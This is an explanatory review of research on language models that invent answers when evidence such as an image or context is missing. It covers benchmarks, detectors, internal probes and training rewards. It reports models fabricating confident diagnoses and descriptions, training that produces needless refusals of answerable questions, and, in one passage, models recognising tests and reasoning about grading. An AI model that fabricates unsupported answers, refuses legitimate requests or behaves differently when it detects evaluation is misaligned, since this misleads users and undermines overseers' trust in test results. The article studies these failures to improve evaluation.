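In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) about real facts, invented people and diseases, and future events. The models stated the most confidence about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and less about obviously unknowable things, such as what was in the next room. Their stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance, so a user would have done better to trust the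 less confident answers.

The models' word probabilities were more informative. Mason and Anand measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible next words, and this measure separated supported answers from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.757. The measure failed for citations, where the models wrote fake references more fluently than real ones. This is probably because a reference has a predictable format and its true details are harder to recall.

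Mason and Anand also prove that a model can't always be honest if it sees only the question. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. They require the model to give the study's conclusion if the study exists and to abstain if it doesn't. A model whose behaviour depends only on the question must do the same thing in both cases, so it fails in one of them. The proof is sound, but its definition of honesty is demanding. It rules out the reply "I don't know of such a study" when the study exists, even though a model that says this is being honest either way.

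Hedging is at least somewhat related to reliability in newer models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models to write code for things that don't exist. Models that invented less tended to hedge more of the inventions they did produce, though the pattern could be chance with so few models. The two oldest models hedged only 4% of their inventions.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 leading models questions such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or tell the client that the outcome was unpredictable. Given only the question, they gave a probability 6.5% of the time. When they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators, this rose to 54.0%, though the probabilities themselves barely changed. In a separate comparison, a panel of invented figures raised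 the rate from 24.5% to 36.8%, while real data raised it to 37.6%.

These figures overstate how recklessly the models answered, because Aggarwal counts any probability as a commitment, even 50%. Only 7.5% of the replies to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%, and an answer of 52% is reasonable for something close to a coin flip. It is more worrying that the models' replies to the client no longer described the outcome as unpredictable. When Aggarwal had the models first classify the question as knowable or not, they labelled it unpredictable 90% of the time, and then gave a probability in only 0.4% of those cases.

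The format of the answer can matter even more. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed models a social media post with 12,400 likes and a count of its replies, but none of the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a definite answer in every field. This is how often they invented a reaction:

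| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 had no more information in prose than in the strict form, so the format caused its inventions, not a failure to notice that the replies were missing. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form at all, which is honest but could crash software that expects a completed form. Even with the extra option, the nine smaller open-weight models still invented reactions 60 to 100% of the time.

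Usman also asked GPT-5.5 to fill in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It chose a mood for the customer, such as "frustrated", in all 20 trials. In the free-text field for a quotation, it never invented one and wrote that no quote was available. Usman didn't test fields for probabilities, but a field that accepts only a number from 0 to 100 also gives the model no way to report that no image arrived. Developers who collect confidence this way could add a separate field for whether the evidence arrived.

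## Tests that take the evidence away

A model that gives good answers about chest X-rays may be reading the scans or picking up clues from the questions. Its confidence can be equally high either way, so it doesn't show which is happening. Researchers can find out by asking the same question several times and changing only the evidence. For the pneumonia question, a full test has four versions.

| What the system receives | What it should do |
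|---|---|
| The patient's own scan | Answer from the scan |
| No scan | Say that no scan arrived; if it adds a probability, give the base rate |
| A photograph of a cat | Say that the image isn't a chest X-ray |
| Another patient's scan | Answer from that scan, so its answer changes if the finding does |

The system usually can't detect the swap in the last row, so that version tests whether it reads scans, not whether it reports that it lacks evidence. "No pneumonia" is the best guess without a scan and also the correct answer for healthy lungs, so only scans that show pneumonia would expose a system that says "no" without using the scan.

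### Descriptions of images that never arrived

To measure how often models describe missing images, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, number plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent the questions without the images and without any hint that something was missing. GPT-5 then judged the replies. A reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned that the image was missing nor expressed any uncertainty.

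The leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The invented details were often very specific. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd.

Adding a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate of mirages to between 90 and 100% for most models. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the API, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. A program could cause the same problem by accident if it recorded that a user attached a file and then lost the file. The model would then have good evidence that an image exists but no evidence about what it shows.

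The scoring can both undercount and overcount mirages. "This may be a harmless mole" doesn't count as a mirage because it expresses uncertainty, but the user still doesn't learn that the photo is missing. A refusal to give medical advice could count as a mirage if it doesn't mention the image. Ten questions are also too few to compare categories, since a measured rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

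### Invented illnesses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro, 200 times each, to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image: a skin mole, a heart trace (ECG), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue sample. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together outnumbered both. The diseases included heart attacks and skin cancers that would need urgent treatment.

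This is worse than inventing findings at a realistic rate. Suppose a system reports pneumonia for 60% of missing scans when only 10% of those scans would show it. It would be wrong 58% of the time, but only 18% of the time if it invented pneumonia at the true rate.

The experiment probably exaggerates what an ordinary user would see, because each request stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which encourages the model to find something to diagnose. Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses leaned towards illness under this prompt, but the results don't show how far they were from the correct base rate, because there is no known rate of disease for scans that don't exist.

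### How much of a test score needs the images?

Developers usually measure how well a model reads images by using benchmarks made up of questions about pictures. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six of these benchmarks without the pictures. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks generally at the upper end.

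Random guessing raises mirage scores, so a high score is less damning than it sounds. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 62.5%. MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, has five options per question, so random guessing scores 20%. GPT-5.1 scored about 44% on it without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Subtracting 20 points from each score first lowers the ratio to 52%. Some ratios were well below the average even before this correction. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and 69% with them.

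GPT-5.1 did far better than chance on questions that were supposed to need a picture. A text-only version of Qwen2.5 with just 3 billion parameters beat radiologists after training on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays it never received. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the correct ones, so a good explanation doesn't prove that a model has looked at the scan.

The researchers propose making existing benchmarks fairer by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. When they tried this with three models and three benchmarks, about a quarter of the questions remained. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

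This method removes too much. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so it would remove about half of a good test. The remaining questions are also unusually hard. GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on them, below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because the filter keeps the questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The filtered score is useful for comparing the three models, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but it doesn't measure how well any of them reads images.

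### When a model knows that it is guessing

Benchmark builders often tell a model to guess without an image to find questions that don't need one. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks than when they said nothing. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without being told in 23 subjects, better when told in five, and equally well in two.

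So asking a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without the image. The researchers suggest that the model relies on obvious clues when asked to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had an image.

The drop in accuracy doesn't establish that hidden patterns matter. The word "guess" may make the model reason less carefully, or the request for a reason may push it towards answers that are easy to defend. Asadi and colleagues accept that they haven't identified the mechanism. They do have some evidence for hidden patterns, since Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when they told it which benchmark the questions came from.

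The model that knew its image was missing scored lower, but this may not be a real drawback of honesty. If the extra points in the other condition came from patterns in the benchmark, they would not help with a real patient. The comparison also didn't measure confidence.

### Why OpenAI found a much lower rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that seems very similar. Researchers removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often the models' replies were deceptive. The rate was 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described the deceptive replies as confident answers about images that didn't exist.

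Several differences could explain why GPT-5 did so much better here than on Phantom-0:

- OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing images and rewarded it for admitting the problem, so the test resembled its training.
- A question about a chart often asks for a particular value, which is hard to make up. "Are there any abnormal findings?" has a plausible stock answer, and GPT-5 replied to a question like this with a full report of clear lungs.
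- The 9% is for a model that reasons before answering, while Asadi and colleagues also tested versions with little or no reasoning.
- Phantom-0 counts every reply that shows no doubt, while OpenAI counted the replies it classified as deceptive.

Neither test changes these factors one at a time, so there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

A later result shows how much one detail can matter. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, splits the missing-chart test by how strictly the prompt controlled the form of the answer. A strict prompt might demand a whole number and nothing else. These are the rates at which the reasoning versions failed the test:

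| Model | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining, much as GPT-5.5 later did in Usman's experiment with forms. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient.

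A model can also get worse at this while getting more honest overall. In samples of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's replies and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed the problem with charts. The 9% for GPT-5 isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table because the two documents describe the scoring differently.

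### Wrong images and blank ones

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when they receive an image, but a useless one. The researchers took questions from ten fields, including medicine, documents and video, and paired each question with four inputs in turn: the right image, a wrong one from the same field, a wrong one from another field, and a black rectangle. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the resulting 19,004 cases.

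The researchers report mirage rates from 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases, but a quarter of those cases had the right image, so the highest possible rate was 75%. Among the cases where a model should have refused, the rates run from 76% to 100%.

That still overstates the problem, because some wrong images are usable. A system asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia can't detect that the X-ray belongs to another patient, so it can reasonably answer. Even if the best of the 14 models had mirages on every wrong image from the same field, those would account for only 25 of its 57.3 points. The other 32.3 points would come from the half of the cases with a black rectangle or an image from another field, so the model still answered at least 64.6% of those.

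Miah and colleagues mainly aimed to build a detector that stops such answers before they reach the user. It relies on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. At each of CLIP's many layers, the detector finds the ten parts of the image that best match the question and averages their scores. The match tends to grow stronger in the later layers when the image is the right one, and to stay flatter or vary without a clear pattern when the image is wrong or blank. The detector combines this growth with CLIP's final score using fixed weights, so it needs no training of its own.

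Used alone, it let through 10% of the cases it should have stopped. The researchers then combined it with other signals, including the model's own judgement of whether the image fitted the question. The combined version let through 8% to 10%, depending on the model.

The detector also blocks some good questions. The most accurate combination sorted 88.4% of the cases correctly and wrongly let through 6.4%. The remaining 5.2% were either good questions it blocked or bad images it put in the wrong category. If they were all good questions, it blocked 21% of the good questions in the experiment. Refusal was the right response in three-quarters of the experiment's cases, but in ordinary use nearly every image is the right one. If 100 of 10,000 requests had a wrong image, the detector would let about 9 of them through and might block as many as 2,000 good requests.

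Ordinary software can check whether a file arrived and tell the model, so a missing file doesn't require a special detector. It can also help to have the model first classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. When Miah and colleagues tried this, the more capable models caught many of the bad inputs, but weaker ones still called most images related.

### Signs of a mirage inside the model

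A model may ignore an image it has been given. Asadi and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used that comparison to look for signs of mirages in the internal activity of two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

1. They asked each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the model said without the image that it couldn't answer, they labelled it "non-mirage-like".
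2. They rephrased each question four times. Sometimes a small change in wording switched the label, which gave them two replies about the same image with opposite labels.
3. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's activity while it processed the image, the question and the reply.

On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, probes on the models' main internal signal were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, against 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the reply was right 62% of the time for Ovis and 59% for Qwen. The models' internal activity therefore carried some information about the label that this classifier didn't extract from the words.

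Another probe, which used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, was right 97% and 96% of the time. But the labels came from comparing the replies in those same two runs. Nearly identical replies are likely to come from similar activity, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

Another problem with the labels is that a matching answer is only weak evidence that the model ignored the image. A model that reads a healthy scan carefully will answer "no pneumonia", but so will a model that ignores the scan or has none. This problem is worse when one answer is much more common than the others.

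Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false internal image and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would help only with the first kind. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the wording contains few clues. They present this as a hypothesis, and confirming it would require changing the suspected signals and observing what the model does.

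### Taking away part of the text

The evidence missing from a question can also be a sentence. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests 20 models on 20 sets of questions. The sets include more than 35,000 questions that the models should not answer outright, such as those with unknown answers, false assumptions or missing details.

For three of the sets, the researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and removed everything before the final question. "Ana has 12 eggs and uses 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" They kept the original problems in the test so a model couldn't do well by declining every question.

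The paper reports recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, because most models rarely abstained when they shouldn't have. Recall was close to perfect on one set of questions about things nobody could know and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Perhaps an impossible question is easier to recognize than an ordinary medical question that lacks one detail.

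The most surprising finding was that models trained to reason at length abstained less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with versions that lacked this training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and letting them reason for longer generally reduced abstention further. Sometimes a model expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing details and gave a definite answer. Training that rewards only right answers could easily have this effect.

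These results are old by late 2026. The newest models tested came out before GPT-5, and the 24% comes from only two reasoning models. When OpenAI ran AbstentionBench on two later reasoning models, recall was 44% for o3 and 53% for GPT-5. Reasoning models can therefore get better at abstaining, although GPT-5 still failed to abstain in nearly half of the cases where it should have.

The grading adds some uncertainty. A small language model decided whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with people 88% of the time. If it misjudged abstentions and other replies at the same rate, a model that never abstained would appear to abstain 12% of the time.

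### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of what the company calls input hallucinations. According to a summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the test has two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks the model to use tools it doesn't have, and the other refers to things that aren't there, such as attachments. Mythos Preview passed 84.8% of the first set and 93.8% of the second. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 89.5% and 91.8%.

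Both models still invented something in roughly one of every 12 to 16 cases where an input was missing. Opus 4.7 did better with missing tools and slightly worse with missing context, though a two-point difference on 500 prompts could easily be chance. Detecting one kind of missing input doesn't seem to guarantee detecting the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness in conversations about health. GPT-5.4 asked users for further details much less often than GPT-5.2 did, and was worse at asking when information might be missing. As with the charts, the overall score did not show this weakness. The score, which covers the criteria that doctors most agree on, rose from 94.5% to 96.6% because GPT-5.4 did better in other ways.

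By September 2026, OpenAI was also warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that a model may recognise that it is being tested, and that an absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* had already found that GPT-5 was often aware of being evaluated and reasoned about the grading in 48% of samples. Apollo was testing for deceptive behaviour, but a question about an obviously missing image could look just as artificial.

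### What a good test needs

A better test would ask each question with its own evidence, with no evidence, with irrelevant material, and with evidence that supports a different answer. The wording would stay the same, so that only the evidence could explain a change in the reply.

The designers also need to know the base rate and make sure the system knows it. Otherwise they can't distinguish a bad estimate from a reasonable one about a different group of patients. They could state in one version of the prompt that 10% of a clinic's scans show pneumonia, and in another that 30% do. Without a scan, any probability the system gives should be 10% in the first version and 30% in the second.

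These tests should separately score whether the system mentions the missing scan, whether its answer is right, and whether its stated confidence is reasonable. Here is how some replies would score if the scan is missing and the base rate is 10%.

| Reply | Mentions the missing scan | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No scan arrived. About 10% of scans here show pneumonia." | Yes | None | Reasonable |
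| "No pneumonia. I'm 90% sure." | No | Usually right | Matches the base rate |
| "This could be pneumonia." | No | Unclear | Too vague to score |
| "No scan arrived, but I'm 99% sure it's pneumonia." | Yes | Usually wrong | Far too high |

The second reply would score well on a test that checked only accuracy or calibration, and the last would pass a test that checked only for an admission. Separate scores also show whether a system declined because its answer was probably wrong or because the input didn't support an answer.

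The test needs plenty of questions with good evidence to catch systems that decline too often. Some should look doubtful but be answerable, such as a question about a slightly blurred scan or a general question about pneumonia that needs no scan. OpenAI already reports unsafe replies and needless refusals together for harmful requests to GPT-6 Astra. Developers could similarly report answers given without evidence together with needless refusals, and weight the two errors by how often evidence is missing in practice.

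Tests should also vary the format, because GPT-5.2 did much worse when it could reply only with a number. Testers could ask the same questions through a chat app and through an API, with replies in free text, in a strict form, and in a form that has a field for missing evidence. In some versions, they should say that a file is attached when none is.

Models that recognise a test are harder to allow for. Designers can hide a few requests with missing scans among many ordinary ones, and copy real failures, such as an image that disappears when a long conversation gets cut. They can keep some questions private and make them unlike anything in the model's training. They can also compare replies where the model's reasoning mentions a test with replies where it doesn't, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It would also help to check the results against anonymised real conversations,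 as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2.

The test has to be large enough to detect rare fabrications. If a system fabricates nothing in 300 trials, its true rate could be as high as 1%. For a hospital network that loses 1,000 scans a year, a 1% rate would mean ten fabricated reports a year.

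## Training a model to say it has no information

Developers usually teach a model to answer questions about images by showing it images, each with a question and the correct answer. The right image is always there, so the model never practises replying without it. In one experiment in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, researchers further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, only on questions with the right images. Its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

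### Why a model can get away with ignoring the image

Training of this kind lowers the model's average logarithmic penalty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. Write A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the image. The first model's average penalty is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing both the question and the image. The second model's is H(A | Q). The difference is

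H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information the image adds for someone who already knows the question.

The saving from learning to read images can be small. In the earlier example, the careful reader gave a 40% chance of pneumonia to 200 suspicious scans and 2.5% to the other 800, for an average penalty of 0.33 bits. A model that ignores the scans and always says 10% has an average penalty of 0.47 bits, so learning to read scans that well saves only 0.14 bits per question. The saving is smaller still when a model can work out the answer from the question's wording. The researchers tested five models on ten sets of questions, with and without the images. Seeing the image raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points on questions about scanned documents (DocVQA), but by only 1 point on questions about medical images (MedXpertQA).

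The paper's abstract goes too far when it counts a model that ignores the image as optimal. By the formula, such a model is optimal only if the image adds no information. More plausibly, training may miss a small improvement from using the image, especially because the language part of the model is already good at predicting answers from text before it sees any images.

A second result concerns what the model does when the image is missing. Since every training example has a valid image, the penalty is the same however the model would respond without one. The researchers then suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely:

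p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*).

Here p̂(v | q) is how likely the model takes image v to be, given the question, and v* is the most likely image. The averaging is an assumption, and the last step works only if one kind of image is much more likely than the rest. For the careful reader, averaging over suspicious and clear scans gives the base rate of 10%, which is a sensible probability. Using only the most likely scan, a clear one, gives 2.5%. A model that settles on one imagined scan in this way produces a mirage.

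Even the average would be wrong if the training images were unrepresentative. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy. If half the scans in the training data were suspicious, the average would be 21%. The researchers suggest this bias is why the diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro invented for missing images leaned towards disease.

### Two stages of training

The researchers' method, TIDE, first trains a model to tell right images from wrong ones and then trains it to decline. In the version of the first stage that they analyse mathematically, each image gets a score for how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with a blank image:

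S(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank).

The model sees the right image v₀ among several wrong ones, and its penalty is

−log [exp S(v₀) / Σ exp S(vₖ)].

A model that ignores images gives them all the same score, so with five images the new penalty is log 5, no better than picking one at random. If the image adds some information, the ordinary penalty already ensures that no model that ignores it is optimal, as the first formula shows. The researchers prove that this is still true when the new penalty is added. The new penalty only increases the extra penalty for ignoring the image, and another part of the same theorem limits that increase. If the ordinary and new penalties have equal weight, the extra penalty can at most double, from 0.14 to 0.28 bits in the X-ray example.

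The theorem also doesn't apply to the training that the researchers used in their main experiments. The first stage of that training compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representation of each of five candidate images, and trains the model to match the question to its own image, without using the answer. The researchers did try the theorem's penalty in an earlier version of the study, but it lowered the mirage rate only from 75.9% to 71.8%. That penalty can't train a model how to respond to a blank image, because the term for the blank image is the same for every candidate and cancels out.

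In the second stage, which is much simpler, each training question appears four times: with its own image, with a black rectangle, with a wrong image from the same field, and with a wrong image from another field. The model is trained to give the correct answer when the question has its own image, and otherwise to explain in a sentence that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question is about. The researchers made 12,000 examples from 3,000 questions.

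Most of the benefit comes from this second stage. In the earlier version of the study, it lowered the mirage rate to 9.7% on its own and to 9.4% when it followed the first stage. In the main study, the first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

The target for a blank image is always a refusal, regardless of the base rate. This training therefore doesn't reward the model for adding that about 10% of such scans show pneumonia.

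### Fewer mirages and more needless refusals

The researchers applied TIDE to ten open-weight models, some of them more than once with different random seeds, for 15 training runs. They tested each run on 1,000 new questions, again with four images per question. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. GPT-5.5 judged the replies and counted too many as mirages, but people who checked a sample from one run also found a large drop, from 39.4% to 11.8%.

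Here are the average results for the four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown | Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

In all 15 runs, most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same field. These cases are hard for people too. Two reviewers disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to such images, compared with 13 of 140 replies to blank ones.

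The same difficulty leads to needless refusals. The training includes equal numbers of right and wrong images from the same field, so it pushes a model that can't tell them apart towards refusing each kind half the time. Fields with many remaining mirages should therefore also have many needless refusals. They did in the earlier version of the study, where the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 across the ten fields.

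The rate of needless refusals also varied with the random seed, from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs. An InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of the questions with the right image, and its accuracy on all questions with the right image fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

A rate of 14.8% would be a problem in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 requests came with a wrong image from the same field, then at the average rates in the table, the training would prevent about 13 mirages and cause about 1,200 needless refusals. If those 100 images were blank instead, it would prevent about 73 mirages, but a few lines of code can detect a blank image without causing any refusals.

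Developers can adjust the balance after training by making the model less likely to begin a refusal. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. They could also leave the model as it is and add a detector that blocks answers when the image doesn't match the question, though a detector can't correct wrong answers. The best such detector matched the trained model's 6.0% mirage rate, but the system correctly answered only 38.4% of the questions with valid images, compared with 45.4% for the trained model.

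### Which examples teach a model to decline

To find out which examples mattered, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using only the second stage and varied what they added to the ordinary questions paired with the correct images. The three middle columns show mirage rates.

| Added examples | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, another field | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining at all | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
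| None | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| Blank images and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Unanswerable questions about the right image | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The last row is a test of whether a model only needs practice at refusing. Its training examples used the same kind of refusal sentence, but the problem was in the question instead of the image. The overall mirage rate was 77.3% after this training, compared with 44.7% for the model with no retraining. A single refusal sentence for all bad images worked as well as separate sentences for blank and wrong ones, and randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

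The third row shows how narrow the learning can be. After training on blank images, the model never produced a mirage for a blank image but produced one for nearly every wrong image.

### Teaching a model to say it is unsure

When a model answers from memory, its developers can't simply remove the evidence. They first have to find out what the model knows. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed an early method:

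1. The model answers every question in the training set.
2. The developers write out the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong.
3. They train the model on the results.

After this training, LLaMA-7B expressed uncertainty about 95% to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions. Before the training, it declined to answer 2% to 17% of them, even though the prompt allowed it to decline. Zhang and colleagues describe refusing as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. But a model that answered "I am unsure" to every question would score 100% on unanswerable questions.

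A later test suggests this is a real danger. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with a version of this method, in which the target was "I don't know" whenever all 256 attempts at a question had failed. They then gave the model school mathematics problems. It declined 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before the training.

The labels in R-Tuning depend on whether the model was right, not on whether it had any evidence. If a model says "no pneumonia" for every missing scan and is right 90% of the time, 90% of those examples get the label "I am sure". The training therefore favours "No pneumonia. I am sure." For birthdays the model never learned, its guesses are nearly always wrong, so nearly every label is "I am unsure". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two labels can't express degrees of confidence.

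### A reward of zero for "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target sentence for each question. In the common form that Wei and colleagues used, the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and any other reply earns −1. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, all the replies earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. If the group also contains a right answer, the refusals are below average and become less likely. Training with this reward can therefore only make refusals rarer.

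TruthRL gives refusals a reward of 0 instead, so a refusal now scores higher than a wrong answer but still lower than a right one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that came with search results.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Refusals earn −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Refusals earn 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

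The model also declined questions sensibly. On a set of questions that almost none of the methods in the comparison could answer, it declined 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong.

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A guess at an unknown birthday earns about −0.99 on average, so the model should decline. But answering "no pneumonia" when the scan is missing earns 0.8 on average, so TruthRL's reward favours giving that answer without mentioning that the scan is missing.

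A larger reward for refusing wouldn't necessarily change this. If refusals earn 0.5, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right, as it still is with the blind "no". Wei and colleagues tried this reward on CRAG, and the model declined 33.7% of the questions and got 15.8% wrong. They concluded that a reward of 0 works best, but they counted refusals as 0 when they scored the results. If a refusal is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with 0.5 scores slightly better on average, at 0.52 against 0.49 for the model trained with 0.

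The grader matters at least as much as the reward, because unreliable grading can make a model too cautious. In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues graded the answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, and the trained model answered only 3.6% of the questions and got none of them right.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence q along with each answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

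c − (q − c)²,

which is a point for being right, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model honestly states q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating the true chance that it is right.

Under this reward, answering "no pneumonia, 90%" for a missing scan earns 0.81 on average, and "pneumonia, 10%" earns 0.01. For an unknown birthday, any date with a confidence of 0.3% earns slightly more than 0 on average, while "I don't know" with a confidence of 0% earns exactly 0. A guess with calibrated confidence always earns at least as much on average as a refusal. Training therefore favours the base rate for the scan and a very low confidence for the birthday, and it doesn't require the model to mention that the scan is missing.

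Damani and colleagues removed evidence from some of their training examples. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. They left out one of these two in a third of their 20,000 training examples, and both in another third. They compared their model with one rewarded only for right answers. On HotpotQA, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for their model and 0.37 for the comparison model, and the two were about equally accurate (62.1% and 63.0%). The test questions came with both necessary paragraphs, so the result doesn't show how far the model's confidence falls when they are missing.

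The improvement was smaller on six other sets of questions, where the average gap was 0.21 compared with 0.46. When the model gave several different answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, as with the answers about the red, black and blue car.

The reward needs to include a point for a right answer. Otherwise, a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving a useless answer and stating 0% confidence that it is right. A model that Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier penalty alone did this.

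The logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even with the extra point. An honest guess has a lower average reward than a deliberately invalid answer with 0% confidence, unless the guess is more than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues showed this with a game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1" with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty chose −1 nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, where guesses were more often right.

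### Training with a stated threshold

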